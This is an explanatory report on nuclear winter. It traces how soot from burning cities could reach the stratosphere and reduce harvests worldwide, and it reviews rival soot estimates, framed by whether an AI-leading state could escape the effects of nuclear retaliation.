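# Nuclear winter, famine and resilient food: could a defended AI leader escape the effects of nuclear retaliation?

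## Background: why a nuclear strike can cause hunger far from its targets

Nuclear winter is a period of cold, dim light and reduced rain that could follow a nuclear war and last for years. Soot from burning cities would cause it. If enough soot rose above the weather, winds would spread it around the globe, and it would block part of the sunlight over both the attacker and countries that took no part in the war. Scientists have disagreed since the early 1980s about how severe the effect would be.

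The dispute affects whether a lead in AI could protect a state from the effects of nuclear retaliation. Suppose one state, the AI leader, gains a large enough advantage to destroy most of a rival's nuclear weapons before launch, shoot down most of the rest in flight, and quickly rebuild whatever the remainder hits. By the usual accounting, it has escaped most of the punishment its rival could threaten. But its farms lie under the same atmosphere as everyone else's, so its harvest could still be ruined.

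### The terms of deterrence

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by threatening to retaliate. According to *Nuclear Winter, Nuclear Strategy, Nuclear Risk* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2023), it depends on the adversary believing that a state has both the capability and the will to inflict "unacceptable" damage in return. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already been attacked, and states protect the weapons for it by hiding them, for instance on submarines at sea. Strategists call attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces counterforce and attacks on its cities and industry countervalue. Damage limitation is anything a state does to reduce the harm from retaliation, such as destroying the enemy's weapons first, intercepting them or sheltering its own people.

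The choice of target affects the climate because a dense city holds far more to burn than an isolated missile field, although some naval bases and command posts are in or near cities. Which country the city is in matters less. Interceptors can prevent fires on the leader's own territory, but not the fires that its own warheads light abroad. Scouras and his co-authors argue that, if the science of nuclear winter is sound, any major nuclear power could cause one alone, and no single power could rule one out. They were considering present-day arsenals and defences. They add that the prospect has had little or no influence on US nuclear strategy.

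### From detonation to deaths

The path from a nuclear explosion to a death by hunger on another continent has eight steps, and researchers measure each in its own unit.

1. Warheads detonate. Analysts count them and give the yield of each, its explosive energy, in kilotons or megatons (thousands or millions of tonnes of TNT).
2. Cities catch fire. The measures here are the burned area, in square kilometres, and the fuel load, which is the mass of burnable material in grams per square centimetre.
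3. Part of the fuel burns incompletely and leaves soot, dark particles that absorb sunlight. The unit is the teragram (Tg), or one million tonnes.
4. Some of the soot rises into the stratosphere, the stable layer above the weather. The unit is again the teragram, now counting only the soot that gets there, along with its altitude in kilometres.
5. The surface cools. Climate modellers report the lost sunlight in watts per square metre, the temperature change in degrees Celsius and the rainfall in millimetres per day.
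6. Crops fail or yield less, which agronomists express as a percentage of the normal harvest.
7. Food runs short. The usual unit is kilocalories per person per day.
8. People starve, and the count is of deaths beyond those from blast, fire and radiation.

The first four steps multiply. The soot in the stratosphere roughly equals the number of warheads × the area each one burns × the fuel load × the share of fuel that turns to soot × the share of soot that gets high enough. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) reports that several studies assume a Hiroshima-size bomb burns 13 square kilometres. One influential estimate from 2007 allowed 11 tonnes of fuel per inhabitant. In a district with 10,000 people per square kilometre, that comes to 11 grams per square centimetre, so a hundred such bombs would burn about 143 million tonnes of material. If 2 percent of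 this became soot and four-fifths of the soot reached the stratosphere (both shares are only illustrative), the stratosphere would receive about 2.3 Tg of soot.

If the true fuel load is half the assumed value, the soot is halved too, and improving the climate or crop model won't correct the error. If three of the factors are each too high by a factor of two, the result is eight times too high. Errors can also cancel, but nobody can count on that. In later steps, the effects are no longer simply proportional. A slightly shorter season may reduce a crop's yield somewhat, but a crop with too few frost-free days to ripen yields nothing, so a modest error in temperature can become a large error in food.

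The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review by the body that advises the US government on science, divides much the same path into six stages. Its committee concluded that uncertainty always grows along the path, however well researchers understand any single stage. Many studies skip the early stages by assuming a round quantity of soot in the atmosphere, such as 5 Tg, and calculating the effects from there. This approach is reasonable, but its results are conditional on the assumed quantity, and a famine estimate for 5 Tg is not evidence about whether a given war would produce that much soot.

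### Why rain clears one layer and not the other

The structure of the atmosphere explains why step four determines whether the smoke is a local nuisance or a global problem. The lowest layer, the troposphere, reaches up to about 8 kilometres near the poles and 17 in the tropics. The sun warms the ground, which warms the air above it, so moist air keeps rising and cooling, and its water vapour condenses into cloud. Water droplets form on smoke particles or sweep them up, and rain carries the smoke down.

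Temperature in the stratosphere increases with height because ozone there absorbs ultraviolet light. Rising air soon becomes colder and denser than the air around it and sinks back, so there is little vertical mixing. The stratosphere also has very little water and no rain, so particles leave only by settling gradually or when slow circulation carries them into the layer below.

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) compares how long different particles stay in the atmosphere, using the e-folding time, which is the time a quantity takes to fall to about 37 percent of its starting value. This is about one week for particles in the troposphere, one year for the sulfate droplets that a large volcanic eruption puts into the stratosphere, and six years for soot in the paper's model. At those rates, about 1 percent of smoke in the troposphere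 would remain after a month. After three years, 5 percent of the volcanic droplets and 61 percent of the soot would remain.

Soot stays in the atmosphere longer than volcanic sulfate droplets because it is dark. The soot particles in the model absorb about 69 percent of the light they intercept and scatter the rest, so sunlight warms them and the surrounding air, and the cloud rises further, a process called self-lofting. Sulfate droplets absorb little light and mostly stay at the height where the eruption left them.

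A soot cloud that lasts for years has time to spread far. Robock's group simulated 5 Tg of soot released over a single point in Pakistan, and in the following summer large parts of North America and Eurasia, including most of the grain-growing regions, were several degrees colder. The six-year lifetime and this pattern of cooling are model results that no war has tested. But distant events have spoiled harvests before. The eruption of the Indonesian volcano Tambora in 1815 caused disruption that lasted about a year. Killing frosts struck New England in every month of the following summer, and harvests failed across Europe, with famine in places.

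### The history of the idea

In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke a nuclear war could produce. They considered forest fires burning for two months after the war. According to the National Academies, they projected 200 to 400 Tg of particles over half of the Northern Hemisphere, enough to cut summer noon sunlight by a factor of 2 to 150. They did not estimate the cooling.

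Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983), in *Nuclear winter*, included burning cities and modelled the effects of the smoke by computer. The five scientists, Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, soon became known by their initials as TTAPS. In their central case, a war of 5,000 megatons produced about 225 Tg of smoke, which would cover all of the midlatitudes within one or two weeks. For many wars of several thousand megatons, *Nuclear winter* predicted light levels of a few percent of normal and land temperatures of −15 to −25°C. Its most provocative result was that about 100 megatons on major cities might be enough to cause months of frost. Sagan (1983), in the essay *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, concluded that the world should cut its strategic arsenals to a small percentage of their size at the time.

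Critics attacked the model for being one-dimensional. It treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to bring warmth from the oceans onto the land, and it handled the removal of smoke by rain crudely. Three-dimensional models gave milder results, and *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986), by the climate scientists Thompson and Schneider, argued for a smaller cooling, which people came to call "nuclear autumn". Many readers took this to mean that the idea was dead, but the science podcast Skeptoid rightly points out that the simulations differed in degree and that Thompson and Schneider never dismissed the effect. It also cites a 1986 paper by Joyce Penner of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which showed that the outcome could be minor or massive depending on the amount of smoke, for which published estimates varied widely. By 1990 the TTAPS group had itself lowered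 its estimate of the cooling, as Browne reported in *Nuclear winter theorists pull back* (1990).

The Cold War ended and research nearly stopped. Scouras and colleagues date the lull from 1994 to 2006.

Research on nuclear winter revived in 2007 with studies of a much smaller war. Toon and others estimated the smoke from a conflict in which India and Pakistan each exploded 50 Hiroshima-size bombs over the other's cities. Robock and colleagues then put 5 Tg of soot, the upper end of that estimate, into a modern climate model with a full ocean. In the model, average global temperature fell by 1.25°C and was still half a degree below normal after ten years. Global rainfall dropped by about a tenth. Earlier models could not have shown cooling that lasted this long, because some fixed the height of the smoke in advance and others had a ceiling too low for the soot to rise as far as sunlight would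 lift it. In the 1983 calculation, only about 5 percent of the smoke started out at stratospheric heights.

The 1986 correction made the predicted initial freeze milder, and the 2007 correction made the predicted cooling last longer, so the two are compatible. The 2007 correction may well matter more for food supply, because a freeze of some weeks can destroy one harvest, while several cold years damage successive harvests and leave little time to rebuild stocks.

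In 2018, a government laboratory reopened the dispute by finding that the same India–Pakistan war would barely affect the climate. Congress responded in section 3171 of the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2021, which directed the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for US warheads, to commission an independent review. The National Academies published the review in June 2025. It reports large uncertainties at every stage and includes no new simulations.

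### Arsenals in 2026

Outsiders know the first factor in the chain, the number of warheads, better than the others, though only from estimates. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that the world had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles and available for use, and the rest were awaiting dismantlement. States had placed 4,012 on missiles or at bases with operational forces, including 2,100 to 2,200 on high alert.

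| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The total is far below the 1986 peak of about 70,300 warheads (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). But the hundred bombs in the 2007 scenario equal only about 1 percent of today's usable warheads, or a sixth of China's. Most modern warheads are also much more powerful than the 15-kiloton bombs in that scenario. The most numerous type on US submarines yields 90 kilotons, and some Russian land-based missiles carry 800-kiloton warheads.

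Usable stockpiles are growing again. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) describes China's arsenal as the fastest-growing. China has loaded missiles into new silo fields, and it may now keep some warheads on a submarine at sea. Kristensen and Korda interpret this small deployment, together with an early-warning system still under development, as an effort to strengthen China's ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack.

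## How smoke from a burning city can reach the stratosphere

Smoke from most fires stops rising within a few kilometres of the ground, where rain soon clears it away. To cool the planet for years, smoke has to reach the stratosphere. The fire's heat lifts it part of the way. Water vapour condensing in the rising column releases more heat, which lifts the smoke further, and sunlight can keep raising dark smoke for weeks after the fire is out. Scientists have observed all of this in wildfires, but only one city has burned in a nuclear firestorm, and nobody measured how much soot it sent up.

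### From the flash to one large fire

A nuclear fireball gives off heat in two pulses, and the second carries about 99 percent of it. For a one-megaton weapon, this pulse lasts around ten seconds. According to the National Academies, wood or plastic needs at least 10 to 15 kilowatts of heat per square metre to ignite, compared with the 1 kilowatt that sunlight delivers on a sunny day. Leaves and newspapers outdoors catch fire easily but seldom have enough fuel around them to keep a fire going. Fires inside houses are more likely to spread. Atomic Archive's *The Effects of Nuclear War* explains that heat coming through the windows sets beds and upholstered furniture alight, and that such a fire has to burn vigorously for 10 to 20 minutes before it takes over the room or the house. The blast wave arrives after most of the heat and may blow some of these fires out.

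The blast also starts fires by breaking gas lines and wrecking equipment that gives off heat. These secondary fires reportedly played a large part in Hiroshima, as they did in San Francisco after the 1906 earthquake. But collapsing buildings can also bury fuel under brick and concrete, and in some cases rubble may reduce early burning by 30 to 40 percent. Researchers don't know how well rubble burns compared with a standing building. Firefighters would probably be of little help at first. In Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the bombs destroyed most of the fire equipment, and damage to the mains lowered the water pressure.

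Thousands of small fires can become one large fire if they are close enough together and burn at the same time. Hot air rises over each fire and pulls in fresh air from the sides. Neighbouring fires draw in the same air, so their flames lean towards each other and they may merge under a single column of smoke. If they do, wind blows inwards from every direction, creating a firestorm. The inward wind stops the fire from spreading, and the fire burns nearly everything inside its edge. If the fires do not merge in this way, they may form a conflagration, whose front moves with the wind, as it did when conventional bombing burned Tokyo.

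Analysts in the 1960s worked out four conditions for a firestorm from the fires of the Second World War:

- a fuel load of at least about 4 grams per square centimetre;
- at least half of the buildings on fire at the same time;
- a surface wind below 3.6 metres per second;
- a burning area of more than 1.3 square kilometres.

These are rules of thumb from a handful of cases. The fuel threshold is the load that the analysts estimated for Hiroshima. Hamburg, which burned in a firestorm in 1943, had about 15 to 20 grams per square centimetre. Few cases fall between the two, and nobody knows at what load below Hiroshima's a firestorm becomes impossible. This makes it hard to predict whether a modern city would burn in one. In a detailed 1991 inventory of American cities, the average load was 1.4 to 2.1 grams per square centimetre of urban land, which is below the threshold, although industrial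 districts averaged 4.4 and a dense centre can hold far more. The National Academies committee knew of no climate study that had applied the four conditions. Most such studies assume that every detonation causes a mass fire, which the committee considers unlikely.

Nagasaki is the obvious reason to doubt that every warhead dropped on a city would start a firestorm. The bomb was somewhat more powerful than the one dropped on Hiroshima three days earlier, yet the fire covered only about a quarter of the area and no firestorm developed. The usual explanations are that Nagasaki had less fuel within reach, that gaps between the built-up districts acted as fire breaks, and that hills shaded parts of the city from the flash. Two cases are too few to estimate a probability, but a calculation that assumes a Hiroshima-like fire for every warhead is based on the worse of the two.

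### Why a column rises higher than a line

A firestorm may send its smoke much higher than a moving front that burns the same amount of fuel, because less cool air mixes into its plume. Rising hot air drags in the cooler air beside it, a process called entrainment, and the mixture is less buoyant. Suppose a fire covers 12 square kilometres. If it is round, its edge is about 12 kilometres long and the air at its centre is nearly 2 kilometres from the outside. If it is a strip 200 metres wide, it is 60 kilometres long, its edge is about 120 kilometres long, and none of its hot air is more than 100 metres from cool air. Simulations that compare fires of equal area also produce higher plumes over the more compact ones.

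Wind further limits the plume's rise by tilting the column and mixing in more air. *Upper Atmosphere Smoke Injection from Large Areal Fires* (2020) simulated fires of the size that bursts of 15 and 100 kilotons might set, varying the wind, the humidity and the stability of the lowest layer of air. Wind and moisture were important, and stability much less so. The simulations used wildland fuel at 1.3 grams per square centimetre, a tenth or less of the study's estimate for buildings and refineries. This fuel burned off the initial area within minutes and left a weaker fire around the edge, so the simulations never produced a firestorm. They are therefore a better guide to the effect of weather than to the height that smoke from a burning city would reach.

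### How much of the lift comes from water

Rising air cools as it expands, by about 10°C per kilometre if it is dry. The surrounding atmosphere also gets colder with height, but more slowly, at perhaps 6°C per kilometre. The temperature difference between a hot plume and the air around it therefore shrinks by about 4°C with each kilometre. Once the difference is gone, the plume stops being buoyant and the smoke spreads sideways.

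Moist air can rise higher than dry air because water vapour releases heat, known as latent heat, when it condenses into cloud. A kilogram of humid summer air may contain 15 grams of vapour, and condensing all of it would warm that air by about 37°C. Ordinary thunderstorms reach the top of the troposphere on this heat alone. Researchers disputed whether a burning city, which is much hotter at the bottom than any thunderstorm, needs the water at all to lift its smoke that high.

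Nathaniel Tarshish and David Romps of the University of California, Berkeley, took up that question in *Latent Heating Is Required for Firestorm Plumes to Reach the Stratosphere* (2022). They began by asking how much warmer than its surroundings a dry plume would have to be, one kilometre above the ground, to climb to a tropopause (the boundary between troposphere and stratosphere) at 15 kilometres. Without any mixing the answer is about 60°C, because the plume has 14 kilometres to go and loses 4°C on each. With mixing, the requirement becomes

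T = (e^(14/ℓ) − 1) × 4 × ℓ

where T is the extra warmth in degrees and ℓ is the mixing length in kilometres, the distance over which the plume takes on the properties of the air around it. The two authors set this length at about five times the radius of the fire. A fire with a radius of 10 kilometres then needs 66°C, hardly more than in the case without mixing. A fire with a radius of 1 kilometre needs about 300°C.

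They then simulated plumes over fires of different sizes and strengths to find out how warm the air gets at that height. At a heat output of 50 kilowatts per square metre, the maximum was about 25°C, give or take 10, over a fire about 1 kilometre in radius. Making the fire bigger did not make the air warmer, because a bigger fire draws in a stronger wind along the ground, which dilutes the hot layer just above the flames. The most favourable plume they considered, over a fire 10 kilometres in radius giving off 100 kilowatts per square metre, was about 32°C warmer than its surroundings, half of what it would need.

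The final simulations put moisture back into the air. They used the atmosphere from the 2018 Los Alamos study, which had simulated dry air and found little danger in an India–Pakistan war. The simulated fire was circular, 2 kilometres in radius, and gave off 40 kilowatts per square metre for an hour. In dry air the smoke collected at about 5 kilometres. At 70 percent relative humidity it rose to the tropopause, which was at 12 kilometres in this atmosphere. The simulation was repeated at humidities from 0 to 90 percent in steps of ten. Above 50 percent the smoke ended up at or above the tropopause, and at 20 percent or less it behaved much as if the air were dry.

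This seems to settle that dry plumes don't reach the stratosphere, at least outside the polar regions, where the stratosphere is lower. Earlier simulations by several groups had also left dry smoke below the stratosphere, with one exception from 1988 that Tarshish and Romps could not explain. It also means that the smoke's height would depend heavily on the weather that day. The same bombs on the same city could send smoke to 12 kilometres in a humid August and to less than half that height in a very dry spell.

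However, the model treated smoke only as a marker carried by the air. The smoke could not seed cloud droplets or fall out with the rain, and the air was still at the start, with no wind to break up the column. The simulations therefore show how high the air rises, but not how much soot remains in it when it gets there.

### What the Kuwait fires tested

In early 1991 Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 oil wells in Kuwait, and some of them burned until November. Sagan and several colleagues had warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disturb the Asian monsoon, a warning Sagan later acknowledged was mistaken. The smoke turned day into night over parts of the Gulf and lowered temperatures there by several degrees. But it stayed mostly below 6 kilometres and remained in the air for only weeks, and the feared global effect did not occur.

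Sceptics of nuclear winter have cited Kuwait ever since, and they have a point about overconfidence, since some of the same scientists forecast both nuclear winter and the effects of the Kuwait fires. Kuwait is less useful as a test of firestorms, because the wells burned as hundreds of separate jets scattered over the desert. Together they burned about five million barrels a day, so each gave off roughly half a gigawatt of heat. The estimates that Tarshish and Romps collected for Hiroshima, 20 kilowatts per square metre over a radius of 1 kilometre, amount to about 63 gigawatts in one place. Desert air also contains little moisture to help smoke rise. On the physics above, one would expect Kuwait's smoke to stay low.

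### Rain takes smoke out, sunlight lifts it

The moisture that lifts the smoke can also wash it out as it rises. "Black rain" fell on Hiroshima on the afternoon of the bombing, bringing some of the soot back down.

It is hard to say how much of the soot rain would remove. Fresh soot repels water, so droplets don't form on it easily. It becomes easier to wet as organic compounds and sulfates coat it, but measurements in wildfire smoke cited by the National Academies suggest that this takes a day or more. Air in a strong plume reaches its final height within minutes to hours. This suggests that much of the soot would escape being rained out, unless the thick smoke of a city fire coats the particles faster than forest smoke does. Nobody has measured how much soot rain removes after a nuclear explosion, so there are no data to check the models against.

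If soot survives the ascent to the upper troposphere, where there is less rain, sunlight can carry it into the stratosphere over the following days through self-lofting. Researchers used to leave conflagrations out of climate studies because they assumed that the smoke stayed low and rain removed it. Because of self-lofting, they now take seriously the possibility that smoke from a fire too weak to push it into the stratosphere might still get there later. The starting height is still critical. In one set of global simulations of wildfire smoke, it influenced how much smoke reached the stratosphere and how long it stayed there more than any other factor did.

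Self-lofting was a theoretical idea in the early 1980s, but satellites have since tracked it twice on a large scale. In August 2017, fires in British Columbia and the northern United States produced a pyrocumulonimbus, a thunderstorm set off by a fire's heat. According to Popular Science's *Recent wildfire smoke was so devastating*, the smoke first settled at about 12 kilometres, then kept rising as its soot absorbed sunlight. Within two months it had reached about 23 kilometres, and satellites could still detect it after eight months.

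The Australian fires of 2019–20 were larger, and their smoke rose as high as 16 kilometres during the outbreak around New Year, according to *Uncovering the Drivers of Extreme Wildfire Plume Heights*, a summary of work at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology. Atmospheric models had consistently underestimated the height of such plumes. The Karlsruhe group reproduced the observed heights with a simulation that included the heat and moisture released by the fires, which is consistent with what Tarshish and Romps found for cities. Sunlight then heated the smoke and lifted its main body from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, and some of it reached 35 kilometres.

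The only real attempt to measure what share of a fire's smoke reaches the stratosphere also comes from Australia. The National Academies committee estimated that the fires emitted about 7.5 Tg of particles. Three satellite-based estimates of the amount that reached the stratosphere ranged from 0.4 to 2.1 Tg, with an average of 1.1. Dividing the stratospheric amount by the total, and allowing for the errors in both, the committee arrived at 28 percent, plus or minus 27, so the share could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than half. The average also includes many fires that never produced a thunderstorm, and the fiercest fires probably sent a larger share of their smoke into the stratosphere.

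The Australian fires prove that sunlight can lift smoke by 15 kilometres or more, but they put up too little of it to show what a nuclear winter would be like. Forest smoke is mostly organic matter, and models match the observed rise only if soot made up about 2 to 2.5 percent of the smoke. That leaves between 0.02 and 0.03 Tg of soot in the stratosphere, less than a hundredth of the 5 Tg in the standard India–Pakistan scenario.

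Smoke from a burning city would probably be darker than forest smoke. Burning buildings emit roughly four times as much elemental carbon, which is close to pure soot, as organic carbon, while forest smoke contains more than ten times as much organic carbon as elemental carbon. Darker smoke warms more in the sun and should rise faster. Some simulations of nuclear war treat the smoke as pure soot, which makes it rise very fast and last longer. City smoke may fall somewhere between forest smoke and pure soot, but nobody has a good measurement of what a burning city puts into the air.

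Li, Dykema and colleagues (2025) used aircraft to sample five-day-old smoke from a fire-driven thunderstorm at the top of the troposphere. Such smoke had hardly ever been measured directly at that age. They found unusually large particles, which have a measurable cooling effect that current climate models may not reflect, according to Harvard's *New Science Advances Study lead by Frank Keutsch* (2025). *Large particle size and thick coating influence pyrocumulonimbus smoke radiative forcing* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that particles in the Australian smoke grew to a radius of 0.25 micrometres, compared with less than 0.1 for smoke near the ground. This doubled the amount of light the smoke scattered and absorbed. The particles' coatings warmed the stratosphere by a further 1 to 1.5°C, because coated soot absorbs more sunlight than bare soot.

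If city smoke ages in the same way, a given mass of it would block more light and rise more readily than models with small, bare particles predict. Testing this requires more flights, and more are under way. NASA's *Chasing Fire Clouds in Utah* (2026) reports that NASA aircraft were sampling smoke from these storms in August 2026, and in September PBS News' *'An unworldly experience.' Why scientists flew into firestorm clouds this wildfire season* (2026) covered an airborne mission to study them. However, all of these flights sample smoke from burning vegetation.

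### The cloud over Hiroshima

There is little evidence of how high smoke from burning cities has risen. The Hamburg plume of 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres. Some photographs of Hiroshima exist, but few are from the American side. *The clouds of Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2026) points out that documenting the mission was secondary to the crews' job of carrying it out. Earlier estimates of the smoke's height from photographs depended on several uncertain assumptions.

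In 2026 Romps and colleagues found another way, published in *Geophysical Research Letters*. It starts from two words in the flight log of the *Enola Gay*, the aircraft that dropped the bomb. In the Nuclear Museum's transcription, the bomb left the aircraft at 9:15, Tinian time. At 10:52, 97 minutes later, the navigator, Theodore Van Kirk, wrote "Cloud gone". *2 Words in an Overlooked Flight Log Reveal a Chilling Detail* (Starr, 2026) puts the aircraft between 750 and 764 kilometres from Hiroshima by then, at an altitude of about 7,440 metres. That distance is consistent with the log, whose last position before the remark, at 10:41, is about 680 kilometres from the city. Another eleven minutes of flying would account for the rest.

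To be visible from so far away over a curved Earth, a cloud has to be very tall. The lowest possible line of sight from the aircraft just touches the sea at the horizon and then climbs away from the surface towards Hiroshima. If D is the distance to the city, a the altitude of the aircraft and R the radius of the Earth, the top of the cloud has to be at a height of at least

h = (D − √(2Ra))² / 2R

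If D is 750 kilometres and light travels in straight lines, the horizon is 308 kilometres from the aircraft, the remaining 442 kilometres lie beyond it, and h is 15.3 kilometres. But air is denser near the ground and bends light downwards, so an observer can see somewhat past the geometric horizon. A common rule of thumb allows for this by making the Earth's radius a sixth larger, which lowers h to about 12 kilometres.

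Because the bending makes such a difference, the team calculated it instead of using a rule of thumb. They took the changes in temperature and pressure with height from three reconstructions of that day's weather. They ran the calculation 100,000 times, varying the aircraft's position and altitude and the state of the atmosphere within their uncertainties. In 95 percent of the runs, the minimum height of the cloud top was at least 11.3 kilometres. The top may have been higher still. A military memorandum from the same day records that the crew's view was "limited by haze and not curvature of the Earth", so the cloud was still above the horizon when they lost sight of it.

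The result depends little on whether haze or the horizon hid the cloud. If it was the horizon, the cloud's top would have been roughly on the line of sight when it disappeared, which gives nearly the same height. The result depends far more on the assumption that the crew could see the cloud until shortly before the entry. If they last saw it at the 10:41 position and Van Kirk noted the loss later, the same rule of thumb gives a minimum height of about 8 kilometres. The 95 percent figure accounts for errors in position, altitude and weather, but not for a late entry by the navigator, which would be hard to simulate.

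It is also unclear which cloud they were watching, because the log has only the word "cloud". The museum's note to the log identifies it as the mushroom cloud produced by the explosion. Romps and his colleagues take it to be smoke from the firestorm. Theirs is the more natural reading for an hour and a half after the explosion, because an explosion's own cloud is over fairly quickly, while the fire burned for hours.

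If they are right, the height is good evidence that moisture helped lift the smoke. The scaling that Tarshish and Romps found implies that a fire as weak as Hiroshima's would leave the rising air about 14°C warmer than its surroundings at a height of one kilometre. That warmth would carry the smoke only another 3.5 kilometres in dry air, even with no mixing. Something else must have lifted it to 11 kilometres, and condensation on a humid August morning is the obvious candidate. The two papers share an author, but the log and the plume simulations are independent.

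The study concludes that the fire lofted soot "well into the upper troposphere", which is consistent with nuclear winter scenarios. It did not find that the soot entered the stratosphere, which usually begins at around 15 kilometres or higher at Hiroshima's latitude in August. Smoke at 11 kilometres would have been well placed for sunlight to lift it further, as happened in 2017, but there were no satellites to record whether it did. A sighting from 750 kilometres away is also not enough to determine how much soot the cloud contained, because thin and dense smoke would give the same minimum height.

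The temperature record doesn't establish the amount either. Carbon Brief's *Did bombing during second world war cool global temperature* describes a search for cooling from all the cities that burned in the war. The researchers expected the smoke to have cooled the world by 0.1 to 0.2°C. The record is compatible with a dip of that size, but temperatures vary from year to year and measurements from the 1940s are poor, so they could not tell whether the smoke had any effect.

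## How much soot a war would put there: the rival estimates

Every figure for the soot from a future war comes from multiplying estimates together or from a simulation. For an India–Pakistan war with a hundred Hiroshima-size bombs, the published work implies from a fraction of a teragram to several teragrams of soot in the stratosphere. Scientists at the University of Colorado and Rutgers University produced the higher figures. A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory published a much lower one in 2018, and the two sides have argued in print about why their figures differ.

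### One fire, then a hundred

For a single fire, with the share of fuel that burns counted separately, the multiplication has five factors:

stratospheric soot = burned area × fuel load × fraction burned × soot per unit of fuel × fraction lofted

The first four give the amount of soot that leaves the fire. Researchers have used them for burning vegetation since 1980, and the National Academies committee suggests using them to find out why studies of nuclear war disagree.

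The fire at Hiroshima burned about 13 square kilometres. To calculate the heat it released, Toon, Turco and colleagues (2007), in *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts*, assumed 16 grams of fuel per square centimetre, which comes to 2.08 million tonnes over the whole area. If all of it burns and each kilogram leaves 20 grams of soot, the fire emits about 42,000 tonnes of soot. If rain in the smoke column removes a fifth of that and the rest reaches the stratosphere, one fire delivers 33,000 tonnes, or 0.033 Tg, and a hundred such fires deliver 3.3 Tg.

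The table shows what happens to the 3.3 Tg if one factor takes a lower value and the other four stay the same.

| Factor | Starting value | Lower value | Soot from 100 fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burned area | 13 km² | 3.25 km² | 0.8 Tg |
| Fuel load | 16 g/cm² | 1 g/cm² | 0.2 Tg |
| Fraction burned | 100% | 50% | 1.7 Tg |
| Soot per kilogram of fuel | 20 g | 7.7 g | 1.3 Tg |
| Fraction lofted | 80% | 6% | 0.25 Tg |

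The lower values are all plausible. The burned area is roughly the same as Nagasaki's, and 1 gram per square centimetre is close to the fuel load in the Los Alamos simulation. Toon's own group later assumed that only half the fuel burns where no firestorm forms. The National Academies committee cites 7.7 grams as an average for burning buildings, and 6 percent of the soot had reached the stratosphere by the time one Los Alamos run ended.

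Soot estimates depend most on the fuel load and the fraction of soot lofted, and the two are connected. A fire with little fuel gives off little heat, so its smoke stays lower and rain removes more of it. A low fuel load therefore reduces both the amount of soot produced and the fraction lofted. The fuel load is uncertain even for Hiroshima. The estimate on which the firestorm threshold is based is about 4 grams per square centimetre, a quarter of the value in the example.

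### Where 5, 37 and 150 teragrams come from

Toon and his co-authors had no inventory of what could burn in Indian or Pakistani cities, so they estimated it from population. They began with an estimate that the developed world contained about 11,400 million tonnes of wood, fuel, plastics and roofing around 1980. They divided this by its 1.1 billion people and settled on 11 tonnes per person. A separate survey of American cities gave 8.7 to 17 tonnes per person, depending on how many people lived in the surveyed zones.

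They could then use a population map with grid squares about a kilometre wide to estimate the fuel in the area any bomb would burn. They did this for 50 bombs of 15 kilotons on dense urban targets in each of 13 countries. The estimated average fuel load was 12 grams per square centimetre for the United States, 28 for Pakistan, 35 for India and 50 for China. An attack on American cities would produce 1.2 Tg of soot and one on Chinese cities 5.2 Tg, because many more people live within each burned area in China.

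India and Pakistan together come to 6.6 Tg by this method. But the method counts as much flammable property for a resident of Karachi as for a resident of Hamburg. Toon and colleagues concluded from figures on cars, rubbish and carbon dioxide emissions that people in poorer countries probably have a third to a half as much. They did not apply this correction in their country table. Applying it would lower the total to 2.2–3.3 Tg. The 5 Tg that became standard is the top of the group's range of 1 to 5 Tg for a regional war.

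Surveys of buildings also suggest that 35 grams per square centimetre is too high for India. One survey of homes in Kanpur, listed by the National Academies committee, found an average of 30 kilograms of combustible material per square metre of floor. Since 35 grams per square centimetre equals 350 kilograms per square metre of ground, reaching that load would take nearly twelve storeys of such housing on every piece of land, including streets. Shops, warehouses, vehicles and fuel depots would add to what the homes contain, but few districts are built up that densely. In rich cities too, population is a rough guide to the amount of fuel. In Washington, DC, the fuel per person ranges from 3 to 38 tonnes, depending on land use.

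The figure of 20 grams of soot per kilogram of fuel also depends on what burns. In the inventory behind it, wood makes up 83 percent of the fuel but produces only about 40 percent of the soot. The rest comes from petroleum products, plastics and asphalt roofing, which are several times sootier than wood. The committee's figure for burning buildings may be so much lower partly because it leaves out refineries and fuel tanks. That figure would be too low for an oil port, and the higher one would be too high for a residential suburb.

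The 5 Tg is also the amount of soot that enters the atmosphere, and only part of it reaches the stratosphere, where it matters most. Mills, Toon and colleagues (2014), in *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict*, started their climate model with 5 Tg at heights of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres, a range mostly below the stratosphere over South Asia. In the model, sunlight then lifted 60 to 70 percent of the soot, or 3 to 3.5 Tg, into the stratosphere within a couple of weeks.

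For larger wars, Toon, Robock and Turco (2008), in *Environmental consequences of nuclear war*, kept the method and scaled up the fires. They assumed that the burned area grows in proportion to the yield, so a 100-kiloton warhead burns 86.6 square kilometres. A study in 2019 added a larger war between India and Pakistan, with 250 weapons. Most later work on climate and famine starts from some version of these scenarios:

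| Weapons | Total yield | Soot | Soot per kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 of 15 kilotons (India–Pakistan) | 1.5 megatons | 5 Tg | 3,300 tonnes |
| 250 of 100 kilotons (India–Pakistan) | 25 megatons | 37 Tg | 1,500 tonnes |
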